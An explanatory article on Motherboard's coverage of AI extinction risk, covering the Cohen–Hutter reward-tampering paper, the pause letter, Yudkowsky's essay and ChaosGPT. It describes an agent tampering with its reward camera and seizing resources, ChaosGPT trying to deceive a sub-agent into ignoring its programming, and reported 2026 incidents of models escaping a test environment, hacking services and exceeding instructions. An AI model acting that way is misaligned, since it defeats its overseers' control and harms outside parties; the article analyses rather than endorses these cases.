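# How Vice's Motherboard covered AI extinction risk, the pause letter and ChaosGPT

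## What was Motherboard, and what had it said about AI risk before the pause letter?

Motherboard was the science and technology section of Vice, a media company that built a young audience with immersive, often irreverent reporting. In 2022 and 2023 its reporters covered a series of warnings that artificial intelligence could end humanity. They were mostly sceptical of the warnings and gave more weight to the harm AI systems were already doing.

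The dispute Motherboard was covering has two main camps. The AI safety community is a loose collection of researchers, organisations and forum writers who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. They worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though they disagree a good deal about how likely it is and what would help. AI ethics researchers, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, study present-day harms such as wrongful arrests, biased decisions, exploited labour and dangerous advice from chatbots, as well as the power of the companies that build the systems.

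Jason Koebler was Motherboard's editor in chief until the summer of 2023, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). The Daily Beast listed Emanuel Maiberg beside him as one of the top two editors, with Samantha Cole as senior editor and Joseph Cox as senior writer. Chloe Xiang was one of the reporters who covered AI. Their employer, Vice Media, filed for bankruptcy on 15 May 2023 (Pollard, 2023, *Vice Media—once valued at $5.7 billion—has filed for bankruptcy*). A group led by the Fortress Investment Group then bought the company for $350 million. Koebler, Maiberg, Cole and Cox left, and in August they launched 404 Media, a technology news site they own together. In its launch statement, they blamed the failure of new media companies on growth at any cost and heavy overheads, not on a shortage of readers.

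On 22 February 2024, Vice's chief executive, Bruce Dixon, told staff that the company would stop publishing on vice.com and lay off several hundred people (Fortune, 2024). That May, Vice announced a joint venture with a Nashville firm, Savage Ventures, to relaunch its websites, and Axios' *Vice Media partners with Savage Ventures to relaunch digital brands* (2024) listed Motherboard among them. The gaming section, Waypoint, returned that October, according to Aftermath, but Motherboard does not seem to have returned. The vice.com menu had Waypoint and a "Tech" section but no Motherboard when the site published Koepp's *Rockstar Reveals New GTA 6 Artwork of Jason and Lucia* (2026) on 27 September 2026. The company now sells memberships and a revived print magazine, whose summer issue Kharas announced in July in *VICE Magazine Presents* (2026).

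Motherboard's editors are not known to have stated a view on extinction risk, so readers have to infer one from articles by several reporters. Three of those articles appeared in the six months before the pause letter, the March 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for half a year.

### The reward paper and its headline

In August 2022, AI Magazine, a peer-reviewed journal, published "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward", by Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne of Oxford and Marcus Hutter, who held posts at both DeepMind and the Australian National University. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward and learns which actions increase it. People who use the method hope that if they reward the program only when it does what they want, it will do what they want in order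 to get the reward. In an article for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter used a thought experiment to explain why they expect this approach to fail for a capable enough system.

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent (the program that chooses actions) receives whatever number the camera records as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed: reward follows the number on the box, or it follows the number that reaches the camera. These make identical predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so the agent needs an experiment to tell them apart. It puts a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens while the box shows, say, 0.4. The reward is 1, which rules out the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent plans around what the camera records.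 The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives a more everyday example, in which an agent that gets its reward from human smiles glues a photograph of a smiling face to its own camera.

In Cohen and Hutter's account, this cheating becomes dangerous because the agent is maximising the probability of seeing a 1 forever, and that probability never quite reaches certainty. An asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human might damage the camera, and more energy always allows a little more protection. So the agent has a reason to take all the energy it can get, including what people need to grow food, and a sufficiently advanced agent would win the competition for it.

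The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen restated in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical device (the camera, in the example).
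4. Testing the hypotheses against each other costs it little.
5. If nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a game, where winning is possible at all.

Cohen defines "sufficiently advanced" as capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to. He does not expect merely human-level AI to be an existential risk except by helping to create something stronger. He also grants that the assumptions can fail. A program that has only ever seen chessboards would probably break the third, since "the world is a chessboard" is a much simpler theory than one with a computer and a memory cell in it. The fourth is in doubt for an agent that cares only about the near future, because it would sacrifice relatively more by experimenting. Even so,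 using guesses he describes as deliberately optimistic, Cohen gets no better than a 61% chance of survival if human-level AI arrives by 2070. That figure combines one researcher's personal estimates, so it deserves limited weight.

Other people who write about AI safety questioned whether such an agent would try to get reward in the first place. They argued that reward shapes a program during training without necessarily becoming its goal, and that humans don't spend their lives maximising dopamine. Cohen responded by imagining an agent that keeps landing in unfamiliar video games. The score is its only evidence of what counts as success, so it has to investigate where the score comes from. Cohen added that humans have innate drives that no reward signal taught them. The answer seems right about the video games, but it is less clear that an agent would also use that skill to investigate its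 own camera, and Cohen mostly asserts that it would.

Motherboard covered the paper in September 2022 under the headline "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity", which Slashdot repeated. "Will" exaggerates Cohen's claim, which was conditional. Motherboard's own article quoted him as saying that under the conditions the paper identified, catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely". The claim was already extreme without the exaggeration, since Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

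The article's account of the paper's assumptions is a bigger problem than the headline. Its writer correctly noted that the paper calls almost all of them "contestable or conceivably avoidable", but then listed the wrong ones. These included the idea that the AI might resemble humanity, which the paper's argument does not need, and that machines and people would compete for resources in a zero-sum game, which the paper argues for. A reader could think that the authors had assumed their conclusion.

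The writer also made a plain technical mistake, introducing the paper by saying that the most successful AI models of the day were GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which one part of a program produces an image or a sentence and another part grades it. By September 2022 that was out of date, since the best-known language models were transformers and the leading image generators used diffusion. The more important problem is that GANs have little to do with the paper. A GAN's grader is half of a training procedure for making convincing pictures, whereas Cohen's agent acts in the world over long periods and can interfere with whatever rewards it. Readers who weren't told this would not understand the danger and could take "cheating strategies" to mean a quirk of picture software.

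About halfway through, the writer turned to algorithms that were already, in the article's words, "wrecking people's lives". The main source for this part was Khadijah Abdurahman, director of We Be Imagining at Columbia University, who had written about software in the American child welfare system. Abdurahman argued that such systems, besides being inaccurate, classify Black families as deviant and so help decide which families get to exist at all. The writer also cited predictive policing and the use of algorithms to justify welfare cuts, and warned that a long view fixed on extinction "risks losing sight of the present". Abdurahman compared worry about a superintelligent AI to "a fear of God".

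The piece is not quite dismissive. The writer also said that the paper's scenarios, however theoretical, were a reason to move towards more powerful AI "slowly—if at all", and near the end included Cohen's suggestion that his argument should make people more suspicious of the systems they use today. That suggestion is a fairly natural meeting point between the two camps, but the article mentions it only briefly.

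After publication, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, objected to being named. It said it had no part in the work, that Hutter had contributed in his university role, and that the journal had listed his DeepMind affiliation in "error". Motherboard appended the statement, kept the headline, and ran a second story, Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. The reporter noted there that the paper still carried the affiliation and that the first line of Hutter's own website described him as a senior researcher at Google DeepMind. Cohen had asked for a similar correction. Motherboard's policy was to correct a headline only if it contained a factual error, and by that standard there was a stronger case for correcting "will" than "Deepmind".

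The second story then compared the episode with Google's treatment of Gebru, who lost her job there in 2020 after co-writing a paper on the ethics of large machine learning models. Gebru recalled asking whether she could publish under a different affiliation and being "met with laughter". Google had apparently refused Gebru the separation from her employer that DeepMind was now claiming for Hutter, and the inconsistency was worth reporting. The rest of the comparison is strained, because Google pushed Gebru to withdraw her work and then fired her, whereas DeepMind wanted a byline changed, as did that paper's lead author.

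DeepMind would not tell Motherboard whether it agreed with the paper's conclusions, but it has since spoken more openly about the risk. Nolan (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* that its researchers were warning of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". In August 2026, its chief AI officer said that the odds of AI wiping out the human race were not zero, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026).

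### Blaming longtermism for FTX

Cohen wrote his follow-up essay for a prize from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Motherboard turned its attention to the philosophy behind the fund's giving. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, followed effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Longtermism developed within that movement and holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Preventing extinction, whether from AI or other causes, is among its highest priorities.

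Vice's explainer argued that longtermism had helped cause the collapse. Roughly, the argument was that if future people count as much as living ones, and trillions of them may exist, then slightly reducing the probability of extinction outweighs millions of lives today. Someone who believes that will want a lot of money to spend on the problem and may take a harmful job to get it. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, had promoted "earning to give", and an article he wrote with Benjamin Todd in 2017 allowed exceptions to the rule against doing harm, for instance where the benefits were about 100 times larger. Someone who accepts the argument will also take enormous risks, because good works never run into diminishing returns. Bankman-Fried had said nearly that on a podcast, and Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, had endorsed double-or-nothing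 bets on her blog.

A simple bet illustrates the trouble with that last step. Each round, the player has a 51% chance of doubling all their money and otherwise loses it all. The expected total grows by 2% per round, or about 22% after ten rounds. A person who cares only about the expected total would keep playing, even though the chance of having any money left after ten rounds is about one in 840.

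But the calculation includes nothing about the future. A donor who gave only to malaria charities, and who valued the thousandth mosquito net as much as the first, would also keep betting. Longtermism may make the attitude easier to hold, since its causes can absorb almost any sum, but the explainer's best evidence counts against a reckless way of maximising, and people can be longtermists without maximising that way.

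MacAskill did not answer Motherboard's request for comment. The explainer quoted his Twitter posts from after the collapse, which said that effective altruists should "strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning" and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, Bankman-Fried had not listened. The 2017 article gives MacAskill some support, since by the explainer's own account it told readers not to become bankers in order to commit fraud and give away the proceeds. Still, the writer had a point that a rule with an exception for very large benefits is a weak restraint on someone who thinks he is saving trillions of people.

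The explainer's handling of Bankman-Fried's words is harder to defend. After the collapse, he told the journalist Kelsey Piper, in private messages that she published, that his talk of ethics had been largely a front. The writer took this as a "doubling down" on longtermism, meaning that Bankman-Fried had dropped ordinary scruples for the sake of the distant future. The explainer's argument depends on this reading, but the messages are also consistent with him not caring much about ethics of any kind, in which case longtermism explains rather little.

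The argument also conflates its targets. The writer insisted on distinguishing longtermism from effective altruism, then concluded that longtermism is repugnant only because effective altruism is "morally vacuous". Ozy Brennan later objected to this kind of bundling in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a response to Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who had coined an acronym for seven outlooks common in Silicon Valley. Brennan was not writing about Vice, but the objection applies here too, since the explainer relied on Torres for its account of longtermism's "central dogma". Brennan agrees that people in these circles share premises that outsiders miss, but denies that everyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all.

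The most important part of Brennan's case for AI is that the disagreement is mostly about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it with or without a theory of future generations, because the dead would include people now alive. Cohen's paper has no premise about the value of future people. So when the explainer closed by naming moral frameworks like longtermism as the real existential threats, "not rogue superintelligent AIs", its writer had given no reason to think the AIs harmless. The explainer is about who was funding the concern about AI and how they justified their fortunes. Those are good questions for a reporter, but the answers don't affect whether Cohen's six assumptions are true.

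### OpenAI's broken promises

Money was the theme again on 28 February 2023, when Xiang (2023), in *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not To Be*, went through the history of the company behind ChatGPT. This is the most solid of the three articles, largely because Xiang could set OpenAI's own statements side by side. In 2015 its founders described a nonprofit that would work free of any need for financial return and encourage its researchers to share their papers, code and patents. A charter in 2018 spoke of needing "substantial resources". In March 2019 OpenAI set up an arm that could pay investors up to 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft soon invested $1 billion. It licensed its GPT-3 language model exclusively to Microsoft in 2020 and kept the code to itself. (Xiang wrote that OpenAI had "shed its non-profit status" in 2019. Strictly, the nonprofit survived and the new company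 sat underneath it.)

Xiang was responding to a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. She briefly expressed doubt that AGI was near, but she mainly asked whether the public should trust OpenAI with it, given the company's profit motive, its secrecy, and products such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology and was giving users false and hostile answers.

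Many people who fear extinction would agree with most of that. Cohen had told Motherboard in September that there was no point in racing to build systems nobody knew how to control, and a company under pressure from investors is likely to race. They would disagree with Xiang about openness. OpenAI had at first withheld GPT-2 in 2019, citing the danger of malicious use, and Xiang reported the critics' view that this was a publicity stunt. She treated closed code as a broken promise throughout. That is fair if the models are mostly a commercial asset, but if a later model could do serious damage when misused, publishing it would be reckless, and the founders should never have promised to share.

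Xiang's article does not mention extinction. For responses to Altman's post, she went to Gebru, who mocked OpenAI for lacking a consistent definition of AGI, and to Bender. Bender wrote that the people at OpenAI "don't want to address actual problems in the actual world" because that would mean giving up power. She said they preferred to see themselves as gods who could create a superintelligence and be kind enough to align it with humanity.

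## How did Motherboard report the pause letter and Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down?

In the blog post that Xiang criticised, Altman wrote that the most advanced AI projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. A month later, the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), quoted that passage and followed it with "We agree. That point is now."

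The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from technology. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outsiders auditing them, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could carry on. The institute also asked developers to work with policymakers on a list of longer-term measures:

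- new regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar tools, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The letter never mentions extinction. The institute came closest when it asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A footnote cites Cohen's reward paper as evidence of "profound risks", and Osborne, one of Cohen's co-authors, signed the letter.

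### The "Huge Mess" article

Motherboard responded to the pause letter with Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, which a blogger who quoted it credited to Xiang. It began with the signatures, which Xiang put at more than 30,000, far more than most reporters gave that week. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported 1,800 two days later. But Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, shows that the institute itself was claiming over 30,000 by then. The lower figures probably counted the names on display, which the institute had stopped updating while it checked a backlog, and the higher one counted everybody who had filled in the form. The institute's copy of the letter from 5 May gives 27,565.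 Xiang's number therefore had a source, but it very likely included unverified signatures, which is a weakness in an article about fake ones.

Xiang reported that impostors had signed the letter as Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Brandon Gorrell, of the technology site Pirate Wires, also found Bill Gates on an early version, and saw Altman's name return after the Future of Life Institute said it had tightened its vetting. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that somebody had shared the letter on social media before its release and that people had then maliciously added names. It said that the names at the top of the list were now genuine. Xiang included a similar assurance, so her account of a careless launch was fair.

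She was less fair about the signatories who supposedly "walked back their positions". One of her examples was Gary Marcus of New York University, but he had endorsed the letter with a reservation, saying that "the letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, is a better example, since he said he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

Xiang then described longtermism, the institute's ideology, as "a kind of secular religion" that "preaches seeking massive wealth" to spend on the far future. This confuses longtermism with earning to give, much as the November explainer had. She named Bankman-Fried as an adherent and noted that Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015. That information was useful to readers deciding how far to trust the institute, particularly because Musk had co-founded OpenAI and then fallen out with it. Max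 Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. But the sponsors' ideology doesn't determine whether a pause was a good idea, and the letter's argument, like Cohen's, doesn't depend on the value of future generations.

Many signatories did not share the institute's priorities. Two researchers later interviewed or surveyed 37 of the experts who had signed, and found that many neither expected nor advocated a pause and were not mainly worried about existential risk. But all of them thought companies were developing and releasing advanced systems dangerously fast. They spoke about misinformation, job losses, people's attachment to chatbots, and the conditions of the workers who label training data, which were close to the critics' own concerns. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. A group of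 37 can't represent tens of thousands of signatories, but the findings are evidence against the view that the letter was a longtermist petition. They are also a little embarrassing for the institute, since some experts had signed a demand they didn't really support.

Xiang gave most of her space to critics, and Bender had the strongest complaint. The first work the letter cites is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper on language models that she wrote with Gebru and others. The institute used it to support a sentence about the risks of "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence". Bender replied that the harms in the paper "have never been about 'too powerful AI'" but about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems. Tegmark defended the citation in Reuters, saying that citing people only means claiming that they endorse that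 sentence. But Bender rejected that sentence, so she was right that the institute had misused her work. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose research the letter also cites, objected on similar grounds. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was also cited, stood by the letter.

Gebru found it ironic that the institute wanted to halt whatever came after GPT-4 while ignoring the problems with GPT-4, such as "massive data theft" and badly paid African workers left with trauma. She was partly right, because the letter doesn't mention where the training data came from or who labelled it, but the institute did ask developers to make existing systems safer and more accurate.

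Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Motherboard that the letter was "essentially misdirection" that drew attention to hypothetical powers and harms. She wanted companies to disclose more about their models' training data and capabilities, and suggested laws on where and when people may use the models.

Xiang made the views of the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan seem simpler than they were. She reported that he called the letter's questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control "nonsense" and "ridiculous", and added herself that such questions belong to a mindset "that distracts us from current issues". But she then quoted him saying, "I think these are valid long-term concerns". He objected that people had repeatedly used these concerns to divert attention from present harms, and that exaggeration would lead companies to lock down their models,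 making security flaws harder to fix. Someone can believe that and still want research on extinction risk. Xiang offered no evidence that attention was being diverted.

Near the end, Xiang gave two paragraphs to Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and one of the best-known scientists to sign, and one to Tegmark. Bengio said that governments needed the six months to understand, audit and verify AI systems, and warned of a dangerous concentration of power. Tegmark said the worst case was that humans would gradually lose control of civilisation, but that the current risk was losing it "to a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". Xiang wrote that their comments had "hints of fear-mongering" and did not address "a single concrete measure beyond the six-month pause". Concentrated power was also the first item on Bender's list, and it's hard to see why her worry is concrete if Bengio's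 is fear-mongering.

Xiang's verdict applied only to the two men's remarks, but her readers would naturally have extended it to the letter because she never mentioned the letter's list of policy proposals. The list was not hard to find, since Kahn had described most of it in Fortune on 29 March. At least two of the proposals, auditing and liability, could apply to systems already in use.

She could have made the better criticism that the list consists of headings. Kahn pointed out that the Future of Life Institute had not defined a model's "power" or explained how anyone would verify a pause. The institute answered the first point in its FAQs by suggesting a limit on the total computation in a training run. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which it published on 12 April, gave fuller recommendations. It was therefore reasonable to call the letter "vague" in March.

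The Stochastic Parrots authors were more exact when they replied on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quoted another part of their statement, that the race to larger models is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". This is a better objection than most of those in Motherboard's article, because a pause changes the speed of AI development and they wanted the public to have a say in its direction.

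The four main critics in Xiang's coverage all thought the letter neglected present harms. Other people opposed it for asking too much. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote on Twitter that a moratorium was "a terrible idea", because AI was already helping in education and healthcare and only governments could enforce a halt. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* called objections similar to those of Xiang's critics "good and necessary" but still backed the letter, concluding that a brief pause was a minor request.

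### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who had been trying for 20 years to get the AI industry to take the danger seriously, refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he argued that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He wrote that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, and that a failure on the first attempt would leave no one to learn from it. He thought solving the problem could easily take 30 years.

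Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for militaries. Governments would track all sales of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and keep lowering a limit on computing power. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of these chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

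Matthew Gault covered the essay for Motherboard on 31 March under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. The headline is harsh but defensible, because Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to cause extinction and had written that diplomats should treat preventing that extinction as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange".

In his second paragraph, Gault wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, the world must "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". In the essay, Yudkowsky proposed bombing data centres and said that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from training runs, but he did not propose threatening any country with nuclear attack. Gault quoted the sentence about nuclear exchange further down, so an attentive reader could have spotted the difference.

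Yudkowsky clarified the same day that countries should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He admitted that attacking a country for breaking a treaty it had never signed would be extraordinary, though he pointed to Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. He described his essay accurately, but because it ranked another goal above preventing nuclear war, he should have expected a headline like Gault's.

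Yudkowsky's own side was divided over the essay. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said a friend from outside the movement had found it overwrought, while another friend thought it made sense to slow AI down drastically. Some members argued that Yudkowsky was only being frank about what it takes to enforce a serious treaty. One of them cited Osirak and a 2007 Israeli strike in Syria as attacks that had not led to war, but another commenter replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a non-nuclear one. A different commenter wrote that the plan made sense for people who put the chance of doom above 99%, as Yudkowsky did, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%.

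Gault's case against the plan was that nuclear weapons "exist right now" and people have seen and studied what they do, whereas a hostile superintelligence might never arrive. He added that any strike on a data centre in China or the United States would start a war between nuclear powers that could kill billions. Meanwhile, AI was already doing smaller but real damage, for instance when police relied on facial recognition and jailed innocent Black people. He also spent a paragraph on an old forum argument in which Yudkowsky banned discussion of an AI that tortures people who didn't help to build it, though this doesn't tell us whether Yudkowsky is right about the danger.

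The weak step in Gault's argument is from "known" to "greater". Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky's treaty added a 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed five billion people, an expected loss of 250 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the treaty would have to reduce the chance of extinction by a little over three percentage points to break even. Someone who puts that chance at 50% could easily believe it would, but for someone who puts it at 1%, even removing the danger completely would save only 80 million lives in expectation. Gault never offered a probability for either catastrophe, so his argument persuades only readers who already think the risk from AI is tiny.

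Yudkowsky's best reply is the point about first attempts. Nobody can gather the kind of evidence about extinction that Hiroshima provided about nuclear weapons, so demanding it amounts to deciding never to act. But the same could be said of any imagined catastrophe, so Yudkowsky also needs to show that this one is likely. For that, the essay relies mostly on assertion and analogy, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a strong computer. Cohen at least gives critics six assumptions to dispute.

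Gault ended by saying that, with arms control collapsing, it was "asinine" to think one nuclear superpower could convince another to stop working on AI.

### What became of pausing

For three years, events supported Gault's view. In *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023), published that May, the Future of Life Institute complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In September 2023, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, and described their executives as locked in a "race to the bottom".

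The first notable halts came in 2026. That June, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, called for a global pause in a company blog post, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It announced the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. Luccioni worked at Hugging Face when she told Motherboard that the letter was about hypothetical powers and harms. The hack was far less serious than extinction, but it was a real case of AI systems escaping their developer's control.

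Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI halted training again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research and closely monitoring those it uses internally.

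These halts show that a leading company can stop training when it is frightened enough, even in a race. But they fall well short of what the institute asked for in 2023. The letter called for all the leading developers to stop together for six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. One company stopped, the first time for only two weeks, and it kept control over when to resume.

Governments have gone less far. In September 2026 President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety, but they did not agree to stop anything. Condon reported that Trump told reporters afterwards the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot". Gault had said Yudkowsky was ignoring this national rivalry, and as a forecast Gault's claim has held up.

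"Asinine" was still too strong. It implies that the subject isn't worth raising with a rival, and the two presidents have now raised it without anyone threatening an airstrike. Yudkowsky had made the same forecast in his clarification on 31 March 2023, when he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal.

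## What did it make of ChaosGPT and the "rogue drone", and was it right about what AI could do?

A week after Gault's article, Motherboard covered ChaosGPT, a modified version of Auto-GPT that an anonymous programmer made in early April 2023 and showed in a YouTube video. Auto-GPT is a popular open-source tool that turns a language model into an AI agent, a system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. ChaosGPT's five stated goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality.

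### How Auto-GPT worked

A chatbot such as ChatGPT usually answers one prompt and then waits for the next. Auto-GPT, which a game developer named Toran Bruce Richards wrote, gets rid of the waiting. The user types in a goal, and the program goes round a loop:

1. It sends the goal to one of OpenAI's language models, with notes on what has happened so far, and asks for a list of tasks in order of priority.
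2. The model replies with some reasoning and a next action, such as a web search.
3. Ordinary code carries out the action and saves the result to a file, which serves as the agent's memory.
4. The program sends the result back to the model, which revises the task list, and the loop begins again.

Auto-GPT can also start another agent and give it part of the work. Auto-GPT normally asks the user to approve each step, but ChaosGPT's programmer ran it in "continuous" mode, which skips the approvals.

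Early users found it hard to get anything done this way because the program got stuck in loops, left jobs half-finished and went off on tangents. One person who asked it for a series of blog posts was surprised by how far it strayed, and concluded that the user's constant small corrections must do a lot to keep an ordinary chat on track. The few people who reported success had mostly used it for market research, which GPT-4 could do nearly as well without being run in a loop.

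### ChaosGPT's two tweets

Koebler wrote about the video on 7 April in *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023). ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. It found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and generated a plan to tweet about it to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. Then it started a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to research weapons further. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

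That refusal is odd because the GPT-3.5 model that refused to help was apparently the same one that had written the plan. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT was running on GPT-3.5. Whatever OpenAI had done to make the model turn down dangerous requests seems to have worked under one set of instructions and failed under another, though nothing else differed. Koebler didn't remark on this, although it may be the most informative part of the video.

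Koebler was more interested in how little had happened. The program's only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. When a user of Auto-GPT's Discord server posted the video and said it wasn't funny, Koebler disagreed, "for now, at least."

Motherboard followed up five days later with *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*. In a second video, the program had moved manipulation to the top of its list because it was more achievable than destruction. By then the account had about 2,600 followers and was getting fewer than 100 likes per tweet. One tweet said that "the masses are easily swayed", which was a poor way to manipulate them. The article concluded that "we do not currently have much to fear".

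The AI safety community mostly agreed with Motherboard about ChaosGPT itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* said that the program had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons, and that such agents were bad at long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes. But the newsletter drew a different lesson, which was that if somebody one day builds an AI that can do severe harm, only one person has to ask it to.

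If one user in a million would give a powerful agent a destructive goal, out of malice or for a joke, and ten million people have access, then on average ten will do it, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 22,000. So it doesn't help much that nearly everyone is sensible. The Center for AI Safety called this problem the "unilateralist's curse", a term philosophers coined for a slightly different problem, in which well-meaning people each decide alone whether to do something risky and the most overconfident of them goes ahead.

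With ChaosGPT, someone gave an AI such a goal within weeks of the tool's release and put it on YouTube. People could no longer argue that nobody would be foolish enough to do this. One forum commenter admitted spending a long time imagining subtle ways for an AI's goals to go wrong, without considering that a person might just type in a bad one. Others replied that researchers had understood this for years.

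The same forums disagreed about nearly everything else. One commenter wanted the programmer prosecuted, saying the stunt resembled attempted terrorism, while another thought it would greatly raise public awareness. A third was reassured that the program had made no progress toward its goal, and took this as some evidence that wiring language models together would not produce a capable agent. One well-known blogger in the community welcomed Auto-GPT, arguing that people would turn language models into agents sooner or later, so it was better that they start while the models were weak and the accidents small. Otherwise, the first agents might be very capable. A reader objected that the only evidence that people couldn't be dissuaded from building agents was that they had built this one, and hardly anyone had tried to dissuade them. That seems a fair point about 2023, but with so much money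 to be made from agents, persuasion seems unlikely to have worked for long.

### The paperclip maximizer

ChaosGPT is poor evidence for or against Cohen and Yudkowsky's argument, because they feared an AI that nobody had told to hurt anyone. Koebler saw this and pointed out that theorists were worried about extinction as a by-product. He also described their standard example, the paperclip maximizer.

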